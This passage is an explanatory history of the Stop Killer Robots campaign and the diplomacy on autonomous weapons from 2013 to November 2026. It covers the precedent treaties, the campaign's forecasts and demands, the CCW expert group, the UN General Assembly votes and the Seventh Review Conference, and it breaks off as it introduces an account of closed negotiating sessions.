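# Stop Killer Robots and the autonomous weapons treaty: what the campaign expected and what happened, 2013–2026

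## What is Stop Killer Robots, and which earlier treaties gave it hope?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. It started in London in April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its founders wanted governments to agree on a ban before any army had the weapons. They had some reason for hope, because several of them had helped win bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter bomblets) over the previous two decades.

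### The weapons in question

An ordinary armed drone has a remote pilot who watches the video, picks out a vehicle and fires. The campaign's demand did not cover these drones. If a commander sends the same aircraft to patrol a valley and attack whatever its software classifies as a tank, it is an autonomous weapons system, because nobody chooses the particular tank or the moment of firing. Early campaigners usually called such systems "fully autonomous weapons", while diplomats tend to call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

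Some existing machines came close to full autonomy. In a November 2012 interview, published by Truthout as *Killer Robots*, the campaigner Steve Goose discussed a sentry system that Samsung Techwin was advertising as a replacement for human guards. Goose did not count it as fully autonomous because a person could still override it, but he doubted that the person often would.

Missile defence on warships is a harder case. Once the crew has switched such a system on, it can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon on the definition above. But it targets missiles, and few people want sailors to go without it. Wareham (2013), in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, described a workshop on technical questions held the day before the campaign's launch. Participants agreed easily that people must keep control over attacks,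 but they found ship defences useful and acceptable despite their high autonomy. They also worried that any line they drew would seem to approve whatever fell on the other side of it.

Participants at the same workshop noted that a human presence guarantees little, because someone who presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on adds almost nothing to the decision. For this reason, the campaign's standard is "meaningful human control", which concerns how far a person must understand, direct and be able to stop an attack. Governments have never agreed on a legal definition of the weapons. This did not worry the campaign's lawyers in 2013, since negotiators usually settle definitions at the end of treaty talks.

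### How the campaign began

Four academics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. They wrote papers and spoke to journalists, but by Sharkey's own account this had little effect. The British group Article 36 called for a ban in March 2012. On 19 October that year, representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and decided to form a joint campaign. The seven were the Committee, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a body of scientists that works for disarmament.

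The call reached a wide public a month later, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* describes the 50-page report as the first detailed NGO study of the subject. The report made two main legal arguments. The first was that fully autonomous weapons would probably fail the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. The second was that when such a weapon killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer was responsible. Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore called for a treaty and national laws that would prohibit the weapons outright.

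Two days after that, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read the directive as a moratorium of up to ten years on lethal fully autonomous weapons, with the large exception that senior officials could waive it. Campaigners took some encouragement from this because the country that worried them most was hesitating.

About 60 people from some 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013, and Stop Killer Robots launched publicly the next day.

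Jody Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and later founded the Nobel Women's Initiative with fellow laureates. Steve Goose directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch and chaired the coalition against landmines and cluster munitions. He and Human Rights Watch had played a central part in all three earlier bans. His colleague there, Mary Wareham, had worked on the landmine and cluster munition treaties and became the new campaign's first coordinator.

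In its launch statement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) asked governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It called the ban "pre-emptive", meaning that it should be in place before the weapons entered service. The campaign wanted the ban enacted through an international treaty, along with national laws and other measures.

The campaign wanted to ban development and production as well as use, which meant asking governments to stop work on weapons they did not yet have. A treaty that dealt only with use would have added less, because the laws of war already govern how armies use any weapon. The demand went further than the laser ban the campaign's founders liked to cite, which covers only use and transfer. *Precedent for Preemption*, a later Human Rights Watch memorandum to diplomats, limited the ban on research to technology that could serve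 no other purpose or that its makers explicitly intended for such weapons. The ban would therefore not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones.

### Three ways to make a weapons treaty

One possible place for a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, such as how a state joins, while the rules on weapons are in five protocols, each a legally binding agreement on one kind of weapon. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state does not have to accept all five. In July 2023 the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counted 126 parties to the convention but 109 to the laser protocol.

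Any party may propose a new protocol at any time. The Review Conference, which normally meets every five years, makes the largest decisions. Its seventh session was scheduled for November 2026. Between conferences, the parties can set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of diplomats open to all parties. The group's mandate is the agreed text that sets what it may work on, for how long and towards what result.

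All of this works by consensus, which exists when no state formally objects, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A government can let a text pass without agreeing with every line, and put its reservations on the record. But one objection is enough to stop a decision, and other governments that share the objector's view can keep quiet and let it take the blame. According to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), a few countries used the rule at the 2021 Review Conference to prevent progress on incendiary weapons. The rule's advantage is that it reassures the major military powers, which might otherwise stay away.

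A second way is for willing states to leave the forum and write a treaty among themselves. The Ottawa Process produced the Mine Ban Treaty this way in 1997, and the Oslo Process produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) attributes the speed of both processes to a shared purpose, firm deadlines and decisions by vote. States that oppose such a treaty cannot block it, but it does not bind them unless they join.

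The UN General Assembly offers a third way, since it can vote. Resolutions on weapons go first to its disarmament committee, the First Committee, where voting is routine. At the session that opened in 2025, members voted on 49 of the 63 proposals they adopted. The Assembly can also adopt a text that was blocked under consensus rules. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference, which required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly can also convene a conference that can vote from the start, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. That treaty passed by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks.

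### The precedents

The Arms Trade Treaty vote came exactly three weeks before the London launch and was fresh in campaigners' minds. But that treaty regulates trade, so the founders looked to three older cases as precedents for a prohibition.

| Weapon | Start of the campaign | Treaty | Forum | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1986 (Swedish–Swiss proposal); public campaign from 1994 | October 1995 | CCW, by consensus | 9, or about 1 from the public campaign |
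| Landmines | About 1993 (first NGO conference) | 1997 | Ottawa Process, outside the UN | About 4 |
| Cluster munitions | 2004 at the latest | 2008 | Oslo Process, outside the UN | At least 4 |

These start dates are less definite than the treaty dates. The landmine date is that of the campaign's first NGO conference, which Williams said in 2013 had been held twenty years earlier, also in London. The cluster munitions date is the year Thomas Nash, later of Article 36, became coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition. The laser date is the most open to choice, because Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* dates Sweden's first proposal to 1973, which would make the wait 22 years.

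The laser ban was the only one of the three made before the weapon was in wide use, and the only one made in the CCW. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives an insider's history from the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare laser attacks on people illegal, a few interested states opposed them and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the lasers could do to people's eyes and lives.

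Even so, governments called the first CCW Review Conference to tighten the rules on landmines, and the subject reached negotiations only because Sweden kept pressing to leave the agenda open for a new protocol.

In January 1995 the United States still opposed any protocol on blinding lasers, and its objection alone could have blocked one. Within a few months, the Chinese company Norinco offered for sale a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, and an American rifle-mounted laser neared production, so the danger no longer looked remote. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in favour of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon reversed its position and announced that it prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, though it kept lasers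 for targeting and range-finding.

The conference adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October. A few of the most interested states had agreed on its central wording among themselves, and many other governments regretted that it was not stricter.

The same conference failed at its main task, which was to revise the landmine rules. The parties could not finish the revision in Vienna, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the rules they agreed in May 1996 restricted mines without banning them. The governments that wanted a full ban concluded a separate treaty outside the CCW the next year. Campaigners could conclude from these events that the CCW was able to ban a weapon in advance, and that if it stalled, governments could negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

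### What the founders made of them

Speakers at the London conference of April 2013 drew on both lessons. Goose called the work on blinding lasers "a great model" for a preemptive ban. Most people had felt at once that nobody should build a weapon to blind people for life, and he expected the same moral revulsion at a machine that decides whom to kill. Williams answered the claim that autonomous weapons were inevitable by recalling that when the landmine campaign began, people had told its members that a ban was impossible and utopian. Anna MacDonald of Oxfam had attended a similar London meeting ten years earlier to plan the campaign for an arms trade treaty, and had heard that this was also much too hard. Both argued from their experience of helping to prove sceptics wrong.

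None of them claimed that the new ban would be as easy. Williams said that the work would be harder than banning landmines. Goose, who gave the fullest reasons, said that advanced militaries regarded ever greater autonomy as the future of warfare. The campaign therefore opposed a whole method of fighting and the money behind it, while earlier campaigns had each opposed a single weapon. He doubted that anyone could stop the general movement towards autonomy; the aim was to set a limit before human control disappeared. He considered it both a disadvantage and a big advantage that the weapons did not yet exist.

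Brian Wood of Amnesty International was the most cautious about the analogy. Dozens of countries had made landmines, which are simple devices, but he counted only five that were developing autonomous weapons: the United States, Israel, Russia, China and South Korea. A ban needed those five, and Wood asked how anyone would persuade them to join talks on prohibiting what they were trying to build. He therefore thought a process outside the UN, which had worked for mines and cluster bombs, could be very difficult for autonomous weapons, and he suggested a conference under the General Assembly.

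The meeting did not settle the point. Its workshop on international outreach advised against choosing a forum until the campaign had studied governments' positions. Before the campaign chose one, the parties to the CCW agreed in November 2013 to hold a four-day meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2014. Any one of them could have blocked the decision.

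## When did the campaign expect a ban, and when did it expect the weapons?

Campaigners had not named a year for a treaty when the CCW took up autonomous weapons in November 2013. They mentioned several over the next thirteen years, but most were deadlines they wanted governments to meet. If governments missed one of these deadlines, that doesn't mean the campaign had made a wrong prediction.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, for example that there will be a treaty. A claim of feasibility is about what could happen, for example that governments could finish a treaty within a year. Only these two kinds of statement can turn out right or wrong. A demand is about what governments should do, so a campaigner who demands a ban by 2019 has not made a mistake if governments refuse, and may have expected the refusal.

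Even these claims are hard to score. A forecast with no date never definitely fails, though it looks weaker as the years pass. Something that governments did not do may still have been possible, so it is fairer to judge a feasibility claim by whether the speaker allowed for obstacles that people could already see.

### Statements about a treaty

At the London conference of April 2013, Goose said he was confident of success and that "we can get there in the not too distant future", according to Wareham's record of the meeting. Williams told the same audience, "We will ban killer robots." Neither forecast included a date. This was also the founding meeting of a coalition, where speakers would probably have kept any doubts to themselves.

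Goose repeated the forecast in January 2015 to a less friendly audience, a conference of AI researchers in Texas. Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, admitted there were still many doubters, but said his experience told him a ban was achievable and that "there WILL be a legally binding prohibition". He did not seem to expect it within months, since he said that definitions emerge from years of expert meetings and negotiations. He also made a conditional forecast, warning that it would be too late if governments did not embrace a ban soon.

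He put the condition more sharply in December 2016, after the CCW's Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts. "Once these weapons exist, there will be no stopping them," he said in a Human Rights Watch release (2016), which called the new group a major step towards negotiations for a ban.

In an April 2018 statement to the group, which Human Rights Watch published, the campaign asked governments to agree in November to start negotiations and said that a new protocol "could be concluded by the end of 2019". In an article for Human Rights Watch (2018) the same week, the organization's lawyer Bonnie Docherty called for a ban by that date, writing that states "should negotiate and adopt" one.

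The campaign's claim was reasonable about drafting, since the landmine talks had shown that thirteen months was enough time to write a treaty, but it was much too optimistic about politics. The number of countries calling for a ban had risen from 22 to 26 that week. China had also said it wanted a protocol, but it confirmed that it meant a ban on use only. Docherty noted in her article that some states openly opposed a preemptive ban and that others preferred a non-binding declaration proposed by France and Germany. Under the consensus rule, any opponent could prevent negotiations from starting, and they did not start.

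Eleven months later the campaign was warning that a treaty looked increasingly remote, according to the US broadcaster Voice of America's *Chances of UN Banning Killer Robots Looking Increasingly Remote*. Williams said it was "very unlikely" that the year's talks would end with a mandate to deal properly with human control, and she was right. She saw no use in returning to Geneva to hear "the same blah, blah, blah", and suggested that campaigners might have to work outside the UN. The campaign still kept asking for a treaty, and its statement to the March meeting listed nine reasons for one (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

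Wareham gave the fullest account of the timing in an August 2020 interview with SafeGround, an Australian disarmament group, published as *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020). She called regulation inevitable and said, "There will be an international treaty." She thought it was still undecided where governments would negotiate it, how strong it would be and who would join. She called the Review Conference at the end of 2021 "a big deadline", but it applied only to the CCW. If the conference failed, she thought that could be the moment to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere.

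Wareham set a limit of 18 months for a separate negotiation, from launch to adoption. When talks drag on, she said, the committed officials and politicians move to other jobs and the text gets worse. The limit was not a forecast of when the treaty would arrive, because the 18 months would start only at the launch. She said a launch might take a while, and that no core group of governments was yet ready to lead one.

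The 2021 conference failed to open negotiations, and Goose called the outcome "a wholly inadequate response" in a statement for Human Rights Watch (2021). The campaign was already looking beyond the CCW. In a press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2021) announced "new hope for the start of treaty negotiations in 2022". This was more cautious than a forecast, but it included a year, and no negotiations began in 2022. That November, Human Rights Watch complained of nearly a decade of discussion "with no tangible results", as Common Dreams (2022) reported.

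After that, the campaign took its main date from the UN Secretary-General, who wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Campaigners used his target to press them. In August 2024 Human Rights Watch argued that states needed to open negotiations in a new forum to meet it. Stop Killer Robots cited the target that November and added an earlier date, telling governments in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) that it was "watching for an outcome by the end of next year", meaning 2025. Governments had said they would prefer to finish the expert group's work by then, so the campaign was holding them to their own timetable.

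The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but by that January campaigners hoped only that talks on one would begin during the year. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked governments to work towards a mandate to negotiate at the November Review Conference. Campaigners still spoke optimistically. In November 2025, Elizabeth Minor, the coalition's head of policy, had described meaningful regulation as "now possible, and within reach", citing the draft text in Geneva and governments' support for it.

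The campaign's last timetable before the conference allowed one year for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, demands a time limit and says that "given the progress made, one year is sufficient". The campaign repeated the demand in October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). A draft plan by the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer allowed two years.

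The claim resembles the one from 2018, but this time the campaign had better grounds for it. It counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and over 70 that would negotiate from the existing draft. It also took the likely objections into account and told governments that starting mattered more than the choice of forum. The claim is still untested, because the November conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument after Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

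| Date | Speaker | Statement | Kind | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Goose | Success in the "not too distant future" | Forecast, no date | No treaty after 13 years |
| January 2015 | Goose | There will be a binding prohibition | Forecast, no date | No treaty |
| April 2018 | The campaign | A protocol is possible by the end of 2019 | Feasibility | Negotiations never opened |
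| April 2018 | Docherty | Adopt a ban by the end of 2019 | Demand | Cannot be scored |
| March 2019 | Williams | A useful mandate that year is very unlikely | Forecast | Correct |
| August 2020 | Wareham | There will be a treaty | Forecast, no date | No treaty |
| December 2021 | The campaign | New hope for negotiations in 2022 | Hope, close to a forecast | None began in 2022 |
| November 2024 | The campaign | An outcome by the end of 2025 | Demand | Cannot be scored |
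| November 2025 | Minor | Meaningful regulation is within reach | Feasibility | No mandate to negotiate |
| August and October 2026 | The campaign | Negotiate a treaty in one year | Demand and feasibility | Untested |

### When the weapons would arrive

The campaign's founders expected to have time before fully autonomous weapons arrived. *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, cited some military and robotics experts who predicted that the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, or by 2042 at the latest.

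Goose widened the range in London the following April. He said he felt a sense of urgency even though armies might acquire the weapons "5, 10, 20, even 30 years down the road". He added that prediction was very hard and depended on what one meant by fully autonomous. His range ran from 2018 to 2043, so wide that it was unlikely to be wrong. His guess about how the weapons would arrive was more informative. He doubted that armies would wait decades for the necessary artificial intelligence, and feared that they would instead add crude software to existing platforms and rush them into service.

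In Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), Asaro, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and a spokesman for the campaign, recalled that at the start "we said it would be about five to ten years" before armies began to field the weapons. Some campaigners may well have said this, but the upper end of Goose's range at the founding conference was three times as long. Asaro thought the prediction was proving fairly accurate. In February 2020 he knew of no such weapon that any country was actively using in a war zone, and he expected the first in a few years.

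Such a weapon may have been used within a few weeks. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli attacked retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Their weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes on its target. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapons system and wrote that its users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to the operator. But the panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had picked its own target in that fighting, or that one had killed anyone. The manufacturer later said that the drone attacks only when an operator tells it to.

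Later claims of use are more numerous. In November 2024 Stop Killer Robots wrote that armies were using weapons "with concerning levels of autonomy", but did not say the weapons were fully autonomous. By August 2026 it wrote, without that qualification, that autonomous weapons systems "are now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine". Human Rights Watch (2026) referred in September to "growing reports" of deployment. An official of Amnesty International, a member of the coalition, said in November that the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" (Common Dreams, 2026).

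All of these organisations want a treaty, and evidence that the weapons are in use makes their case more urgent. It is also hard to tell how autonomous a drone was in a particular attack. Many drones in Ukraine need a pilot to choose a target on the video feed, after which software steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones don't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the same aircraft would if the pilot let the software choose the target. Investigators who find the wreckage may be unable to determine which mode the pilot used.

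Campaigners also sometimes blur the distinction between weapons that select targets and software that suggests targets to people. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* says the coalition had widened its work to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems. After the November 2026 conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", a broader category than the campaign set out to ban. The campaign's August paper made the distinction clearer by treating the American use of military AI in Iran and the Israeli use in Gaza separately from the autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

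When the weapons arrived depends on how they are defined, as Goose had warned. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, dates from the 1990s, and ships had automatic missile defences earlier. Asaro excluded missile defences because they do not target people or occupied vehicles and buildings. By his standard, the earliest well-known candidate is Libya, about seven years after the campaign's launch, and Ukraine provides a stronger case within about a decade of the launch. The forecast of five to ten years was then roughly right, and anyone who had planned on 20 or 30 years would have started too late. The drones in Ukraine also fit Goose's fear of simple software on existing machines.

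### From a preemptive ban to prohibitions and regulations

As the weapons came closer to being a reality, the campaign was changing its demands. In 2015 Goose had rejected regulation as a substitute for a ban. He argued that if a treaty only limited where or for what purposes the weapons could be used, armies would acquire them and be tempted to break those limits in the heat of battle.

The campaign gradually put more emphasis on human control. Docherty wrote in 2018 that requiring meaningful human control and banning weapons without it were "two sides of the same coin". In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots set out its proposed treaty in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The proposal combined prohibitions with positive obligations, which are things a government must do to keep people in control, according to the campaign's guide to it (Campaign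 to Stop Killer Robots, 2020).

In her 2020 interview, Wareham described what that control requires. An operator must understand the surroundings and what the system might identify as a target, and must have time to deliberate. The machine must be predictable and allow a person to intervene after activation. There must also be limits on where, for how long and against what it operates. These conditions apply to weapons an army is allowed to have, so they amount to regulation, even if the campaign did not yet use the word.

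The public message changed more slowly. In October 2019 Kosmyna (2019), speaking for the campaign at the UN General Assembly, said it was working to "preemptively ban" fully autonomous weapons, and Wareham still used the phrase in August 2020. By 2 August 2021 the message had changed, and Moyes (2021), in *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, wrote for the campaign that the problem called for "both prohibitions and regulations". The campaign therefore changed the substance of its position in November 2019 and its public position by the summer of 2021.

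The campaign gave its reasons in a September 2021 statement. It saw "significant grounds for optimism" in recent submissions by governments, which were moving towards a shared view of the problem and of how a treaty should be structured (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2021). Discussion had also settled on a wider category, covering all systems that process sensor information to select and engage targets automatically. A year earlier, Wareham had stressed that the ban concerned only future weapons. The wider category includes existing weapons such as ship defences, which campaigners had accepted from the start. A treaty that broad has to permit some systems and set rules for them.

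The ICRC had made a similar proposal in May 2021. In *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wrote that both plans would prohibit systems whose behaviour people cannot explain or predict and systems that target people, and would regulate the rest. Agreeing with the ICRC put the campaign in a better diplomatic position than when it was asking for a ban alone.

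The campaign published its mixed proposal four months before the fighting in Libya and more than a year before the UN panel reported on that fighting, so none of this shows that the campaign gave up on a preemptive ban because the weapons had arrived. But its new demand still made sense once armies had the weapons, whereas a purely preemptive ban would not have.

Goose claimed in 2016 that once the weapons existed, there would be no stopping them, and Docherty wrote in 2018 that once they appeared in arsenals, "it will be too late". In August 2026 the campaign believed that armies were deploying them, yet it told governments that they "still have time to act" and that starting negotiations had "never been more feasible". Either the earlier warnings were too strong or the campaign should have given up by then.

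The history of landmines supports the later position. Armies had used mines for decades before governments banned them. Wareham said that mines had killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people before the treaty, which then greatly reduced casualties. Goose knew this history well, so he may have meant something weaker. In 2013 he said it was "extremely difficult to put the genie back in the bottle" and expected it to become almost impossible as armies spent more on the weapons and built them into their war plans.

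The landmine ban is consistent with that version, since armies can give up a single weapon more easily than a whole method of warfare. The United States, Russia and China, which are among the countries the campaign most wants to bind, also stayed outside the landmine treaty. The ICRC, which cites landmines as proof that bans can work, made the more moderate argument in 2026 that once autonomous weapons are widely deployed, the risks will be "far harder to contain".

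## What have the Geneva talks and the General Assembly produced?

The parties to the CCW agreed on general principles in 2019 and on a list of elements for a possible instrument in September 2026. In November 2026 they agreed on a mandate to write the instrument, but they have not produced a treaty or decided whether the instrument will be binding. The General Assembly has passed three resolutions on the subject by large majorities but has not started treaty negotiations.

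### Discussion in Geneva, 2013–2021

The informal meeting that the parties approved in November 2013 took place the following May. Its subject was "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", a phrase that diplomats have kept in the title of the talks ever since. The wording was acceptable to all the parties because it did not commit them to the view that such weapons existed or needed new rules.

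Two more informal meetings, each five days long, followed in April 2015 and April 2016. Diplomats heard from roboticists, lawyers and military officers, and the chairs, from France and then Germany, wrote up the discussion on their own responsibility. Informal meetings could not make decisions for the convention, but in 2016 the participants recommended that the coming Review Conference consider setting up a formal group.

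The Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW still cites that decision as the basis of the talks. Unlike the informal meetings, the Group could adopt reports and recommendations, but the conference did not tell it to negotiate anything. It was due to meet for ten days in 2017 but met for only five, because some governments had not paid their dues and the August session was cancelled. Its first session opened on 13 November 2017, four years after the parties took up the subject.

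The Group's main product in its early years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which it completed in August 2019 and the parties endorsed that November. Governments agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, and that states must check whether new weapons are lawful. Most of this restated existing law. The principles contain no prohibition and do not require meaningful human control, the campaign's standard. Governments instead settled on "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms as long as the use of the weapon stays lawful.

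The parties could next make a larger decision at the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021. The Group had failed to agree on substantive recommendations beforehand, and the parties gave it another ten days of meetings in 2022. They told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the existing protocols, among other things. The Group could therefore consider a new protocol, but no party had committed to writing one.

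### Elements of an instrument, 2023–2026

In May 2023 the Group agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which was already existing law. In November the parties gave the Group the more definite task of formulating a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* summarises the mandate.

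"Instrument" is a deliberately broad term that could mean a binding protocol, a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines. The elements were draft passages that any of these could contain, so governments that rejected a treaty could help write them without conceding that there should be one. The Group had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

The Geneva talks did not finish in 2025, as governments had hoped they would, but support for using their draft was growing. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. The following August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of the convention's membership. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, reported that the parties' shortened annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.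 Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its Dutch chair's remarks to the conference's preparatory committee. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had reached consensus. Campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for stalling, though the text was not yet public (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune).

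*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the Group described the weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack a target, possibly with lethal effect, without operator intervention. The Group excluded cases in which the people planning and carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

The Group then listed measures that would help armies obey the laws of war. Commanders should use the weapons within a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. They should also be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. States should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

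Several of these measures resemble the conditions for meaningful human control that Wareham set out in 2020. But the text lacks the two prohibitions that both the campaign and the ICRC wanted, on weapons that target people and on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper that the Group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. It wanted negotiators to add both bans. The ICRC noted that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support in the Group but was dropped from the final text.

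### The 2026 target and the votes in New York

During the Geneva talks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres separately pressed for a treaty. In November 2018 he told a technology conference in Lisbon that machines with the power and discretion to take human lives were morally repugnant and that international law should ban them. In July 2023 his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace* recommended that governments conclude a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate all others. He had thus moved from seeking a ban to seeking a mix of prohibitions and regulations, as the campaign had by 2021.

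On 5 October 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to governments to launch negotiations on a treaty and conclude them by 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, later described 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, but the appeal gave it as the deadline for concluding them. Neither Guterres nor the ICRC had the power to start the talks, so the date was a recommendation to governments.

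The General Assembly took up the subject in the same months. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, passed on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Members asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and to report on them. On 2 December 2024 they adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and called for informal consultations in New York, which took place over two days in May 2025. The consultations were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW, but had no mandate to negotiate.

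In late 2025 the UN General Assembly turned back to Geneva with resolution 80/57. It called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The request became firmer on 29 October 2026, when the First Committee called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported. The committee votes are the easiest to compare from year to year:

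| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Advance to negotiations |

The majority stayed about the same size even as the request grew more demanding, but the opposition changed. The United States voted for the first two texts and against the next two. In 2026 it voted no with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while China abstained.

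These resolutions are recommendations. They do not create a treaty, and a government that votes for one does not promise to join any treaty that follows. The 2026 text did not specify that the instrument should be binding. The Assembly could have convened its own negotiating conference, as it did on nuclear weapons, but members sent their request to the CCW, which decides by consensus. Four of the five countries that voted no are parties to the CCW, and any one of them could block the request.

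### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments had three main plans to consider when the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. According to Løvold, Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the mandate, had circulated his two-year plan on 23 October. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed a five-year plan for a non-binding document. The table compares these plans with the mandate that the conference adopted, based on details in Løvold and 日本時事新聞.

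| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

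Russia objected to the agenda on the first morning of the conference and delayed the proceedings, according to the US broadcaster NPR (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration or to carry out their formal review of the convention. The final document does not name the countries that objected.

Supporters of a treaty were nonetheless in a clear majority. Halfway through the week, the campaign published a count of 98 states (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A news summary that the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler reposted puts the number in favour of negotiating a binding ban at nearly 100 (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold counted only about a dozen states behind the fastest timetable,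 a one-year deadline, while most delegations in the room backed Schialer's two-year plan.

The majority then bargained its plan away, bit by bit, in closed sessions. Løvold has published the most detailed account of them. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the successive wordings:

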